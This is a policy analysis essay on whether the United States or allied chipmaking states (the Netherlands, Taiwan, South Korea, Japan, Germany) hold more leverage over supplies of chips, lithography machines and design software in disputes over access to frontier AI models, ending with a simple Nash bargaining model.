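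TSMC's customers do most of the designing, however, and many of the largest are American. If TSMC couldn't finish the design kit for its next process, Nvidia couldn't use that process either. Cutting off an allied company that was designing its own AI processor would do less damage in the United States. This is probably Washington's most usable threat against an ally that wants its own chips as well as its own models, but it wouldn't stop the ally from training a model on processors it already had.

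### Machines and servicing

According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, five companies account for an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American. The other two are ASML and Tokyo Electron. KLA makes inspection and measurement tools, which factories use to find defects before they ruin more wafers.

Market share doesn't show how hard a machine is to replace. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal Are Hiding in Plain* reports that the US controls of October 2022 covered 11 types of advanced equipment that had no foreign substitute. The Economist's *The history and limits of America's favourite new economic weapon* claimed more broadly in 2023 that almost every chip factory in the world contains American tools that are hard to replace. In an annual report covered by The Star's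 *Trade tensions could disrupt supply of chip equipment* (2021), TSMC warned for the first time that trade tensions might make key equipment unavailable. Air Freight News names Applied Materials and Lam among the suppliers TSMC relies on.

The list of 11 is four years old, and Chinese toolmakers have improved since. But an ally that turned to them might run into another American restriction, because the House Select Committee on the CCP wants to bar any factory that uses American or allied equipment from also using Chinese equipment. If BIS adopted that rule, a Taiwanese or Korean factory could hardly replace its American machines one at a time.

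A ban on parts and servicing would hurt a factory sooner than a ban on new machines. The American Enterprise Institute says deep ultraviolet lithography machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. Etching and deposition machines generally need parts more often, because reactive gases and deposits damage their chambers. A factory that lost all American parts and engineers would therefore probably lose output within months, though how soon would depend heavily on its stock of spares. The House Select Committee on the CCP makes a milder claim, that chipmakers cannot keep production lines "commercially competitive" without a continuing relationship with the toolmakers.

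### ASML's American operations

ASML is the hardest case for this view because it has no competitor in EUV lithography. Those who think Washington could still coerce it point out that much of its technology is American. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the EUV light sources in San Diego. Each source uses a laser to vaporise 50,000 droplets of tin a second and has over 450,000 components. According to Dylan, only Cymer can build them, using lasers from the German company Trumpf.

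ASML's *Annual Report 2025* also lists a factory in Wilton, Connecticut. Dylan describes Wilton as ASML's largest research base outside Europe and adds that another subsidiary, in San Jose, develops the electron-beam tools that find defects too small for other methods to detect. ASML's *Working in the US* lists two factories, three research centres and 14 customer support sites in the country.

A light source that leaves San Diego for the Netherlands is an ordinary American export, so BIS could stop it without using the FDPR. ASML could then finish only the EUV machines for which it already had light sources. Machines already in chip factories would run for longer, but their light sources need skilled upkeep. Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around the tin nozzle, which engineers can learn to do only through experience.

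Washington already has milder ways to put pressure on ASML, which needs US licences for some products. ASML says it has also become "increasingly difficult" to get licences for foreign nationals to work on programmes involving controlled American items. BIS could slow ASML's research by taking longer over these applications, without announcing any new policy.

Germany could also stop ASML, as surely as Washington could, because the company's sole supplier of lenses and mirrors is the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT. ASML says that without Zeiss it "would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". The American advantage is partly legal. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* finds that allies often have no equivalent of the FDPR or the Entity List. Germany can refuse to export mirrors, but Washington can also claim authority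 over where ASML sends the finished machine.

Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, makes the same argument from the European side. The United States has more ways to manage without Dutch consent than the Netherlands has to replace American customers and parts. Europe also can't easily act as a bloc, because export control is a national power under EU law and Washington prefers to deal with one government at a time.

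### Licensed designs and patents

Synopsys and Cadence also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, which earn Synopsys about $1.7 billion a year and Cadence over $700 million, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. The blocks include links to high-bandwidth memory and fast connections between chips, and engineers have to adapt them to each foundry's process. Synopsys was late in adapting its blocks to Intel's new 18A process, and the early orders went to Cadence. If both companies withheld their blocks from a new Samsung process, chip designers would have a good reason to use another foundry. Samsung would lose future orders, but its existing production could continue.

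American patents give Washington far less leverage than the light-source factory does. ASML joined a US-led EUV research consortium in the late 1990s. In 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, and with it a licence for EUV technology. Dylan says ASML still makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. But patents normally last twenty years, so the original ones have probably expired, and an American patent doesn't cover what a company makes and sells entirely abroad.

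### Customers, plants and protection

The largest customers for AI chips are American. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design them, as do Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If these companies all took their orders elsewhere, TSMC and SK Hynix would lose much of the demand that pays for their expansion.

ASML would feel the loss indirectly. European sales made up less than 1 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to Casteels. ASML reports that customers in Taiwan provided 25.5 percent of its 2025 sales and customers in South Korea 25 percent. Much of the equipment they buy goes into factories that serve American chip designers.

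However, American companies would have to find another supplier before they could use this leverage. Memory is scarce, and an AI company that refused to buy from SK Hynix would probably run short before SK Hynix ran out of customers. American buyers could more plausibly move future orders, for example to Micron for memory or to Intel for logic chips. That could seriously threaten a firm planning a new factory, but would take years to have its full effect.

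Allied firms also have property and staff within reach of American courts. TSMC has plants in Arizona, Samsung has plants in Texas, and ASML has American sites too. A company with factories in the United States would find a fine or a denial order much harder to ignore. In a dispute over chip supply, though, Washington would be penalising plants that it encouraged these companies to build in order to reduce its dependence on Asia.

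Finally, allied governments rely on American protection. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from Bocconi's Institute for European Policymaking, says the US government even brought its support for Ukraine into the talks over ASML. Taiwan and South Korea have more to fear from such a threat than the Netherlands, because they face hostile neighbours directly. But the threat works only while allies expect the protection to continue. *NATO foreshock runs deep through the Netherlands to China*, a 2024 opinion piece in Defense News, argues that doubts about America's commitment to NATO would make it significantly harder to put pressure on ASML.

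### The design-software cut-off of 2025

The US government did cut off design software in 2025, though to China and only for about six weeks. BIS wrote to Cadence and Siemens on 23 May, and Synopsys received its letter on 29 May. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), which summarised Cadence's account, Cadence needed a licence to supply design software if any party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere. BIS cited the risk of military use, but Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the ban as a response to China's delays in approving rare-earth exports.

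All three companies suspended sales and access to technology in China, according to Caixin Global's *US Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China Amid* (2025). Together they held more than 80 percent of the Chinese market, according to an EE Times China estimate cited in TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025). After talks in London and a call between the two presidents, China announced a framework on 27 June under which it would review export applications and the United States would cancel its restrictions.

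BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July. Synopsys (2025) said that day that it was working to restore access, and Cadence said the same in a filing reported in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). Siemens had restored full access by 3 July, according to *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025).

The episode shows how fast Washington can withdraw this input. BIS sent letters to three companies, and they complied, including the one with a German parent. BIS didn't have to publish a regulation or add anyone to the Entity List.

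The suspension also gave Chinese customers another reason to look for other software. Excluding newly acquired Ansys, Synopsys's revenue in China fell 22 percent in its 2025 financial year, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. They attribute the drop to tighter export restrictions and local competitors, so the six-week suspension explains only part of it. Synopsys managers said companies they couldn't sell to were "looking for alternatives".

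The episode's implications for allies are less clear. Designing a chip takes much longer than six weeks, so nobody found out how long Chinese designers could have held out. Siemens's compliance is also weak evidence, because its software business is in the United States and no German order required it to keep supplying China.

Washington lifted the ban as part of a deal with China, which controlled something the United States needed. The ban may have helped bring China to that deal, but China may equally have used its own chokepoint to get the ban lifted. An ally that makes memory chips or lithography machines might hope to do the same, though it would be smaller than China and much more dependent on American protection.

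### Could Washington carry out the threat?

Cutting off TSMC or SK Hynix would also cut off supplies to Nvidia and its customers. Allied governments know this, so they may not believe a threat to do it. In 2024 the Biden administration signalled that it might apply the FDPR to allied toolmakers. CEPA's *No Carrots, Just Sticks* reports that AMD's shares fell by more than 10 percent, Applied Materials' by 7.8 percent and Nvidia's by 6.6 percent. Officials then suggested that they would exempt the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A fall in share prices is weak evidence of what a real cut-off would cost, but the retreat shows that a threat against allies can become hard to sustain at home.

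The usual reply is that Washington doesn't need to carry out the threat in full. BIS could delay the licence for one new machine, hold up permits for a few engineers or write to a single software supplier, as it did in 2025. Production for Nvidia would continue, but the ally would face the risk of further restrictions. If the threat persuades the ally to give way, American companies lose little, because Washington doesn't have to cut off supplies.

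The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to write the escalation into law so that officials can't back down as easily as they did in 2024. But the MATCH Act allows a 90-day waiver if four departments certify that talks are making real progress. The waiver leaves sensible room for diplomacy, but it also gives an ally reason to think it can stall.

An ally could also retaliate in small steps, by slowing a few deliveries or postponing maintenance. Dylan thinks a mid-sized country can win such an exchange only if it meets three conditions:

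- It controls something that the leading power can't easily replace.
- Losing that input would cost the leading power more than it would cost the country itself.
- It can withstand escalation for long enough, including pressure through finance or security.

On Dylan's account, the Netherlands meets the first condition but could stop EUV deliveries only by wrecking ASML's business. South Korea and Taiwan may do better on the second, because American AI companies would feel a shortage of memory or logic chips much sooner than a shortage of lithography machines. They probably couldn't meet the third, because they depend so heavily on the United States for defence.

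## The case that the allied chipmaking states hold the stronger hand

In November 2022, during the talks over ASML's sales to China, the Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher said the United States couldn't simply impose its wishes on the Netherlands, "because the Americans need us too". Dylan quotes the remark and argues against it. People who agree with Schreinemacher accept that Washington could badly hurt allied chipmakers, but they point out that the American AI industry can't replace those companies. They think allied governments have been slow to use this leverage.

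Most of those who say this openly are European commentators and research institutes. In the Financial Times column *It is time for Europe to weaponise its chokepoints*, Sandbu (2026) complains that European leaders think only about reducing their own dependence and ignore the power they have over others. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) argues that Europe could use several chokepoints as "geoeconomic deterrence" against both the United States and China. Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) describes ASML's machines as a possible "weapon" for cutting any country off from advanced AI chips. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* more cautiously advises leaders to keep such leverage within allied coalitions as a deterrent and not to use it routinely.

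Officials are more careful. Japan's economy ministry said in 2021 that its chip industry should keep the country "strategically essential and strategically independent" in the US-China contest. The same year Tsai Ing-wen, then president of Taiwan, called the island's chip industry a "silicon shield" against attack from China. That shield works partly because Americans want to protect their supplier, so Taiwan could hardly use it against Washington. The Hague Insider's *Jetten and Macron at ASML* (2026) reports that the French president and the Dutch prime minister visited ASML in September 2026 and called for European technology champions.

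*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, gives a more theoretical version of the case. It sorts possible futures by how fast AI improves and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, Washington has both the means and the motive to restrict access to the best models. A place in the supply chain is most valuable to an ally in that future, but it has some value in nearly all the others. If the gap is small, an ally can use a cheaper model and has less reason to make threats.

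### What American AI companies can't buy elsewhere

| Product | Allied supplier | Share | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC | Over 90% | Mainly Samsung and Intel |
| All lithography machines | ASML | 94% in 2025 | Nikon, among others |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | None |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Carl Zeiss SMT | 100% | None |
| Ordinary memory (DRAM) | South Korean companies | About half of world capacity | Micron, among others |
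| High-end photoresist | Japanese companies | About 75% | Unclear |

The TSMC and memory figures come from *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a study for the think tank CSIS. JPMorgan made the 94 percent estimate for lithography, reported in Huxiu's *欧洲做得出光刻机，为什么做不出与中美抗衡的大模型平台？* (2026), an article on why Europe can make lithography machines but not leading AI models. The photoresist figure is the weakest, as it comes from an anonymous web page, *The two-sided chip-chokepoint war* (pq-cybarg), and is at best a rough guide.

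The memory figure understates South Korea's position in AI. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are Korean, so its share of HBM is probably well above half. American buyers can also get HBM from Micron, but they have no alternative supplier for EUV machines.

They also can't easily get round EUV with another technique. According to Dylan, immersion DUV machines can make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation, and chips at 5 nanometres and below need EUV. Canon of Japan has worked for years on nanoimprint, which stamps the pattern onto the wafer instead of projecting it with light, but the stamps wear out too quickly. Zeiss's mirrors are a further obstacle to copying the EUV machine. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to bounce it through a vacuum off mirrors with hundreds of layers, each a few nanometres thick.

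ASML makes only around 70 EUV machines a year, and Huxiu says customers have booked its capacity into 2027. This backlog strengthens the allied case beyond what market shares show. ASML can turn away an American buyer and sell to the next in the queue, so the refusal may cost it little, while the American buyer can't make up the loss later.

### What an interruption would cost

The harm from an interruption in chip supply depends mainly on how fast American computing capacity would have grown without it. Suppose capacity doubles every year, all new AI processors come from Taiwan, nobody has spare stock and old processors stay in use. After a six-month halt in supply from Taiwan, American companies would have about 29 percent less capacity than they would have had otherwise. After a year, they would have 50 percent less.

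A halt in South Korea's supply of high-bandwidth memory could be nearly as damaging. If South Korea made four-fifths of this memory (an assumption, since the true share is uncertain) and Micron couldn't expand production, the output of new processors would fall by four-fifths. After six months, American computing capacity would be about 23 percent lower than it would have been without the halt.

Stopping EUV deliveries would do much less at first. Output would stop growing but wouldn't fall. Suppose the plan was to raise output steadily by half over a year, and the factories couldn't get more out of their old machines. They would make a fifth fewer chips than planned that year. The shortfall would also start only after a delay, because engineers need time to install a new machine and get it working well.

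In all three cases the existing data centres would keep running, so American companies could still serve their customers and train models, but they would lose growth. Under the first set of assumptions, a six-month halt in Taiwan sets the American industry back by exactly six months. Whether that is a disaster depends on whether a rival keeps building in the meantime. An American government that believed it was in a close race with China might concede a good deal to avoid the delay.

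These are illustrations, and they leave out some large effects in both directions. Companies hold inventories and could move scarce processors to their most valuable work, but investors would probably react long before the shortage was at its worst.

### Boekestijn's proposal

The plainest proposal to use this leverage is Arend Jan Boekestijn's, published on 6 December 2026. Boekestijn wants a transatlantic deal with three parts:

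- Europe gets access to the most advanced American AI models and AI chips.
- The United States keeps its access to ASML's machines, including maintenance and upgrades.
- Both sides agree on joint limits on exports to China.

The threat is that the United States will get no more ASML machines without such access. Boekestijn worries that American companies with better models will develop software and medicines faster, and that European companies will then move their research departments to the United States. The deal would formalize each side's dependence on the other so that neither could exploit it at will.

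Boekestijn doesn't offer to give up European AI in return for access. The same essay calls for European models, perhaps built around the French company Mistral, and for European data centres and chip factories, though Boekestijn doubts that these will be enough to catch up. The proposal is therefore for access as well as independence, which would require Washington to concede more than it would in a bargain where the ally stops building.

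Boekestijn acknowledges that Washington could retaliate through Cymer's light sources, and thinks it has more technological weapons than Europe does. ASML has a monopoly, but Europe doesn't control all the supply chains behind it. The counterargument is that disrupting ASML would also damage the production of chips for Nvidia and Intel.

A Dutch embargo applied only to US territory would stop machines for factories there, such as Intel's and the new TSMC and Samsung plants. That would slow the American effort to make chips at home, but most of Nvidia's processors come from Taiwan, where ASML has already delivered the machines. To interrupt that supply, the Dutch would have to stop sales or servicing to TSMC, which would hurt Taiwan before it hurt the United States.

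The narrow embargo would at least cost ASML less, because it could keep its customers in Taiwan and South Korea, who provided about half of its sales in 2025. The Dutch government might therefore be able to afford to carry out this threat, though it would work slowly. A wider embargo would hurt American AI sooner but would also ruin relations with Taipei and perhaps Seoul.

Boekestijn proposes that Europe open secret talks with China if Washington refuses the deal. Europe would offer some ASML machines in exchange for critical metals, while withholding any machines that would give the Chinese military the very fastest chips. That would make the threat more frightening in Washington, but it would also give the American government a much better security argument for using the foreign direct product rule against ASML.

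### How an ally would withhold supplies

An ally could slow exports without announcing an embargo. Its licensing office could take longer over each application, ask for more documents, or approve machines one at a time. American buyers would be uncertain about delivery, and the ally's government could end the delay without admitting it was deliberate.

Withholding servicing would probably give the allied states more leverage than withholding new machines, as it does for Washington. According to Allen and Goldston, the Dutch government has reportedly already declined to renew ASML's licence to service and supply spare parts for certain machines in China. ASML's engineers work alongside its machines in customers' factories, as Dylan notes, and a customer couldn't easily do the work with its own staff. Disabling machines remotely would be even faster, but whether ASML can do this is disputed.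 pq-cybarg repeats a report that it can disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely, as a precaution against a Chinese invasion.

A company could also change who gets its scarce output. SK Hynix could offer a Korean AI project the next batch of memory and ask an American customer to wait, and TSMC could do the same with packaging. This may need only the company's cooperation, without any export control, and the customer might find it hard to prove that the reason was political.

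Finally, a government can preserve its leverage for later, without cutting off anyone's supply, by stopping its companies from moving their newest processes abroad. American buyers will need Taiwan or South Korea less once new plants in the United States make the same chips.

### What allied law allows

Allied governments have narrower powers than BIS. Allen and Goldston surveyed those powers as of March 2025, with exports to China in mind, so applying their findings to exports to the United States requires some inference.

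| State | Main powers | Difficulty in using them against the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Licences for unlisted goods, for public security or human rights | Commercial retaliation is neither |
| Japan | Licences for listed goods, and its own additions to the list for the sake of international peace and security | Companies can move production abroad |
| South Korea | Licences for goods that a group of countries controls; approval for exports of core technology | Seoul may be unable to list memory alone |
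| Taiwan | Control lists, a list of foreign entities and protection for core chip technology | The United States isn't a restricted destination |

The Dutch government bases its chip controls on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets member states control goods not on the common EU list. The controls don't name China, and Dutch ministers call the policy "country-neutral". Officials judge each application by the product, its use, the customer and the destination. On its face, the licence requirement could cover a machine bound for Arizona as well as one bound for Shanghai, unless a general licence exempts friendly countries.

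Finding a lawful reason to refuse is harder. Boekestijn concedes that Dutch export law gives no basis for commercial retaliation, and that a refusal to supply AI models doesn't count as coercion under the EU's law against economic pressure. A minister might argue that public security is at stake, since the best models are now important for defending computer networks. That argument would be stronger if Washington had cut off government agencies than if it had made European companies less competitive.

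German law offers wider grounds, allowing Berlin to restrict exports to protect its essential security interests or public order, or to prevent "disturbances to German foreign relations". But German officials told Allen and Goldston that allies are effectively exempt from the country's own additions to the control list. Zeiss's shipments of mirrors to ASML also stay inside the EU, where only highly sensitive items need a licence. Berlin would probably find it easier to hold up replacement optics bound for Taiwan than to stop the supply to ASML's main factory.

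Japan has come closest to doing this. In July 2019 it removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners and began to require individual licences for hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals used in chipmaking. The episode shows that one American ally will sometimes use its chip materials against another.

Japan's case also shows how companies can get around such controls. A World Bank analysis cited by Allen and Goldston found that Japanese companies moved production of the chemicals to their subsidiaries in South Korea. Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so its control covered exports from Japan but not what Japanese companies made elsewhere. Production of EUV machines would be far harder to relocate than production of chemicals, but the Dutch government also lacks such a rule, so it couldn't use its ordinary export controls to stop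 ASML's American factories from supplying American customers.

South Korean law gives the government much stronger control over exports of technology than over exports of goods such as high-bandwidth memory. Until August 2024 the Foreign Trade Act tied the control list to the four international export control regimes, which add items by consensus. An amendment now also allows controls based on "equivalent" cooperation among several countries. Seoul therefore may not be able to list high-bandwidth memory by itself, but might if the Netherlands and Japan joined it. For technology, companies need the trade ministry's approval to export any of 76 core technologies, and the ministry has blocked transfers to China to protect Korean competitiveness, even without a military link. It could probably use the same power to stop a company from moving its newest memory process to the United States.

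Taiwan controls exports of strategic goods under its Foreign Trade Act and lists a few places, including Iran and North Korea, as restricted regions. China is listed only for certain chipmaking equipment. To use these controls against American customers, Taiwan would have to list the United States as a restricted region or an American company as a restricted entity. Either step is hard to imagine while Taiwan relies on American arms. Taiwan is more likely to withhold its chipmaking processes. In 2022 it created a list of core technologies, including methods for making chips at 14 nanometres and below, and gave them extra legal protection.

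International commitments are another obstacle. CSIS points out that the Wassenaar Arrangement, one of the four regimes, says it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". National controls can go further, as the Dutch and Japanese ones do, but a government that openly aimed its controls at the United States could hardly defend them as ordinary non-proliferation policy.

### Governments and the companies they would rely on

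A government may have the power to stop a sale that its company is eager to make. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says the United States buys 80 percent of advanced chips (Zafar, 2026, *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*). ASML had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe during 2026, according to DCD's *ASML’s revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe*. A company in that position has little commercial reason to risk its business so that Europeans can use better AI models.

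Fouquet has also warned the EU against intervening directly in chip supply. According to TechNews' *ASML 執行長籲歐盟停止「官僚干預」，扶植本土冠軍企業才是解方* (2026), a Taiwanese report of his remarks, he asked how Europe could intervene in a supply chain it doesn't have, and said officials who try may weaken Europe's ability to build a chip industry.

ASML's interests don't always match Washington's either. It would like to sell more to China, and the Dutch government often sympathizes. But the talks of 2022 to 2024 showed how poorly the company and its government can coordinate even when both want to protect its sales. The scale of ASML's sales to China in 2023 surprised the Dutch government, according to Dylan, and an American official recalled that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, answered American complaints by blaming The Hague. The two would find it much harder to agree on an embargo on ASML's best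 customers.

One way round this is to make the exchange worthwhile for the company. Chatham House, a British think tank, advises countries to negotiate formal partnerships in which they offer frontier AI companies specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. For instance, a memory maker might promise an American AI company a share of its future output if the AI company guaranteed service to Korean customers. This would avoid most of the legal problems, because a company can usually choose its customers without a public-security reason. But the government would have to compensate the memory maker, which could otherwise charge more for its scarce memory.

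The Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* proposes that the EU designate companies such as ASML and Zeiss as "strategic" assets, protect their strengths, and give up its target of making 20 percent of the world's chips. On this view, a modest factory in Germany adds less to Europe's bargaining power than staying ahead in the machines that every advanced factory needs.

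### Pooling the chokepoints

Allies would withstand American retaliation more easily if several of them acted together. In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj agrees with Dylan that ASML alone gave the Netherlands almost no leverage, and concludes that allies should pool their assets. These include Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, and energy from Canada and Norway. The essay takes this list from Judith Dada, who wrote in The Economist after Washington cut off Anthropic's models in June.

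Anton Leicht has put the cost of a frontier AI laboratory outside the United States at $500 billion, and guywj argues that a coalition for leverage would need about the same political commitment but far less money. If the coalition held together, its members might get access to frontier AI without building the laboratory, and if it broke up, they would have learned at much less expense that they couldn't have managed the larger project either.

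Pooling would also spread the pressure beyond chips. Sandbu cites one group's count of 67 products for which the United States depends on the EU for more than 80 percent of its imports, including insulin and specialised machinery. According to another study, Europe controls 80 percent of American uranium imports and Siemens dominates the market for the turbines American data centres need. These figures don't show how quickly Americans could switch suppliers, and a threat to withhold insulin would be indefensible. The turbines are more relevant because data centres need electricity to run their processors.

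The coalition's obvious weakness, as guywj admits, is that Washington could get its members to drop out one by one. Taiwan and South Korea, which rely on American protection, would probably be the first to waver. Without them, the coalition's embargo would take many months to hurt, while its own companies would immediately lose American parts and customers.

### No ally has tried it

The most serious objection to this view is that no allied chipmaking state has ever withheld advanced chips or chipmaking machines from the United States. This is consistent with the American negotiators' lack of concern about Dutch retaliation. One person Dylan interviewed said that using ASML as a weapon would take a degree of "risk acceptance" that the Dutch "have not been prepared to show".

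The reply is that no ally has had a strong enough reason to carry out the threat. For the Dutch, some lost sales to China weren't worth a fight with the United States, their main protector. But an ally that lost access to the best AI models, or had to abandon its own, might suffer damage to its whole economy and its defences. It would then have more to gain from carrying out the threat and less to lose, because its relationship with the United States would already be worth less.

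This is plausible, but the events of June 2026 give it only weak support. No European government held back ASML's machines during the nearly three weeks without Anthropic's best models, and several joined Pax Silica. Three weeks is too short to organise an embargo, and the governments may have expected Washington to relent, as it did. A ban lasting a year would be a better test. Europe 2031, a scenario that runs to March 2031, suggests that Europe would do badly in one. In the scenario, Europe has few means of demanding access and spends the following years on technological sovereignty while neglecting to build leverage.

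## The case that neither side can afford to use its power

If European governments took Sandbu's advice and used their chokepoints against Washington, it would probably respond by using more of its own and by spending heavily to depend less on Europe. Several political scientists and economists expect both sides to lose from such an exchange. They accept that Washington and its allies have power over each other, but they think a full cut-off would wreck much of what each side wants to protect, and that even small threats give the other side a reason to look for new suppliers.

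### Weaponized interdependence

Much of this work builds on Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized interdependence* (2019), which argues that the networks behind global trade and finance also give some states a means of coercion. Most of the traffic in these networks often passes through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can collect information from the traffic (the "panopticon effect") and shut an adversary out (the "chokepoint effect").

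One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, but Americans sat on its board and it kept a copy of its data in Virginia, as Newman told Krugman in *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence* (2026). For years these ties gave Washington less power than one might expect. When American investigators demanded SWIFT's data, the company refused, and the US Treasury supported the refusal to protect the financial system from the security agencies. The Treasury reversed its position after the attacks of September 2001.

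Farrell says weaponized interdependence requires a fairly centralised network and a great power that can pressure whoever runs the hubs. The SWIFT story suggests that the great power also needs officials willing to apply that pressure.

The chip industry meets these conditions well. ASML is a European hub with a vital American factory, much as SWIFT was a European hub with an American data centre. Export licensing also gives Washington information, because applicants must tell BIS who is buying what. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI's supply chain, applies both effects to the refined materials at the start of that chain, where governments exercise power by granting or refusing export licences.

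But SWIFT is a poor guide to a dispute with an ally. The United States used its power over finance against countries like Iran, which had no comparable hub to use in return. In a bargain over Dutch or Korean AI, the target would have a hub of its own. Farrell and Newman warned of this change in their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Weaponized World Economy", writing that other powers can now "leverage chokepoints of their own".

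### The economic security dilemma

Farrell told Krugman that weaponized interdependence is "not an equilibrium", because each use gives other states a reason to defend themselves or retaliate unless the dominant power is extremely careful. In October 2026, Farrell, Newman and Yeling Tan, who studies China's economic policy, expanded this warning in a Foreign Affairs essay, *The Chokepoint Trap*. The essay criticizes the "chokepoint view" that a great power should control as many chokepoints as it can and deny them to its adversaries. Farrell's blog post about the essay, *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (2026), attributes this view to the Biden and Trump administrations and to Beijing. The EU has been slower to adopt it, partly because the relevant powers are split between Brussels and the member states.

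The paper criticises governments for tracking their own and their rivals' leverage without asking what happens when everyone builds it up at once. It predicts an economic version of the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed decades ago. In that dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours can't be sure it won't attack, so they arm too, and all of them end up less safe.

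Allies could alarm one another with policies that each government can honestly call defensive. The United States subsidises chip factories at home so that it will need Taiwan less. Taiwan, whose safety depends partly on being needed, keeps its newest processes on the island. Officials in Washington might then conclude that Taiwan is withholding its best technology and press for more factories. If the EU protects ASML as a strategic asset, Congress might start to see the company as a supplier that could one day refuse to sell.

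Governments are building up economic weapons and defences. Fishman's *The Age of Economic Warfare* reports that the number of trade restrictions enacted worldwide more than tripled between 2019 and 2024. One allied leader, the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney, accused great powers at Davos in 2026 of treating "supply chains as vulnerabilities to be exploited" (quoted in Fishman, *How to Fight an Economic War*, 2026). This doesn't prove that everyone has become less secure, because a country that had no defences in 2019 may well be safer now that it has some.

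Tan's *Industrial Policy and the US-China Economic Security Dilemma* (2020) also found that the dilemma isn't automatic, because foreign governments' reactions to Chinese policies didn't depend neatly on whether the policies were offensive or defensive. Some offensive policies led to cooperation, while some defensive industrial planning caused resentment because it kept foreign investors out of the market. Tan concludes that a government can't escape the dilemma just by signalling its intentions accurately. If this holds for allies too, reassuring statements won't be enough, and Washington and The Hague would need to consider how their policies affect each other's companies.

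Quah (2025) presents a simple model in which national security concerns make little difference up to a tipping point and an increasingly large difference beyond it. Two nations can then find themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by protecting itself whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Other nations can help them escape the dilemma.

How much this should worry Washington depends on timing. Norrlof (2025) expects the dependencies that governments exploit to collapse "eventually". If allies need fifteen years to replace an American product, an administration could use its leverage several times and leave the consequences to its successors.

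### A simple bargaining model

Suppose Washington asks an ally for a concession, and both sides will carry out their threats if talks fail. The United States would then lose U and the ally would lose A. If the ally concedes, it loses x, and we assume Washington gains the same amount. All gains and losses are measured from the present situation, with normal trade and no concession.

If the United States and the ally reach a deal, the United States gets x and the ally gets −x. If they don't, the United States gets −U and the ally gets −A. Compared with no deal, a deal therefore leaves the United States better off by x + U and the ally better off by A − x.

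In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two people who bargain equally well. They should choose the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible, which here is

(x + U)(A − x).

Nash showed that this is the only rule that satisfies a few reasonable conditions, such as leaving no joint gain unused and treating identical positions alike. To find the maximum, set the derivative with respect to x to zero:

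(A − x) − (x + U) = 0, so x = (A − U)/2.

The ally concedes half the difference between the two losses. Each side is then (A + U)/2 better off than after a breakdown, so they share the avoided damage equally.

The numbers below are invented.

| Case | U | A | Ally concedes | Combined loss if talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ally alone | 30 | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| Several allies together | 70 | 50 | −10 | 120 |
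| One ally, with both sides more dependent | 130 | 150 | 10 | 280 |

An ally on its own would lose more than the United States, so it gives up 10. When several allies act together, the American loss rises to 70, so Washington concedes 10 instead, perhaps by guaranteeing access to its models. In the last row, both sides have become much more dependent, but the terms are the same as in the first. The only difference is that together they would lose 280 instead of 80 if the bargaining failed, which is why people who hold this view worry more about a breakdown than about who would win.

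The second row assumes that A stays at 50, which favors the allies because Washington could retaliate against all of them. If their combined loss rose to 90, they would again concede 10. Acting together helps them only if it raises the American loss by more than it raises their own.

The losses also have to be measured by what each government would give up to avoid a breakdown, not by lost sales, because losing $50 billion would be far more serious for the Netherlands than for the United States.

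The model also suggests how much Washington would have to give an ally in return for giving up frontier AI. Suppose a lone ally would lose 40 by giving it up and Washington would gain 40. The ally should make a net concession of only 10, so Washington would have to give back 30 in model access, computing power or security guarantees.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that failed talks lead to a full breakdown. If both governments think there is only an even chance of that, their expected losses halve to 15 and 25, and the ally concedes 5. A threat that neither government believes wins no concession, however much damage it would do if carried out.

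In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns making offers, and the more patient side gets the better deal. Giving the United States a bargaining weight w adds this to Nash's formula and makes the concession wA − (1 − w)U. Washington then gets 18 from the lone ally if w is 0.6, but only 2 if w is 0.4. An American government in a close AI race with China might be the less patient side, but so might a government in Seoul or Taipei that urgently needed American protection.

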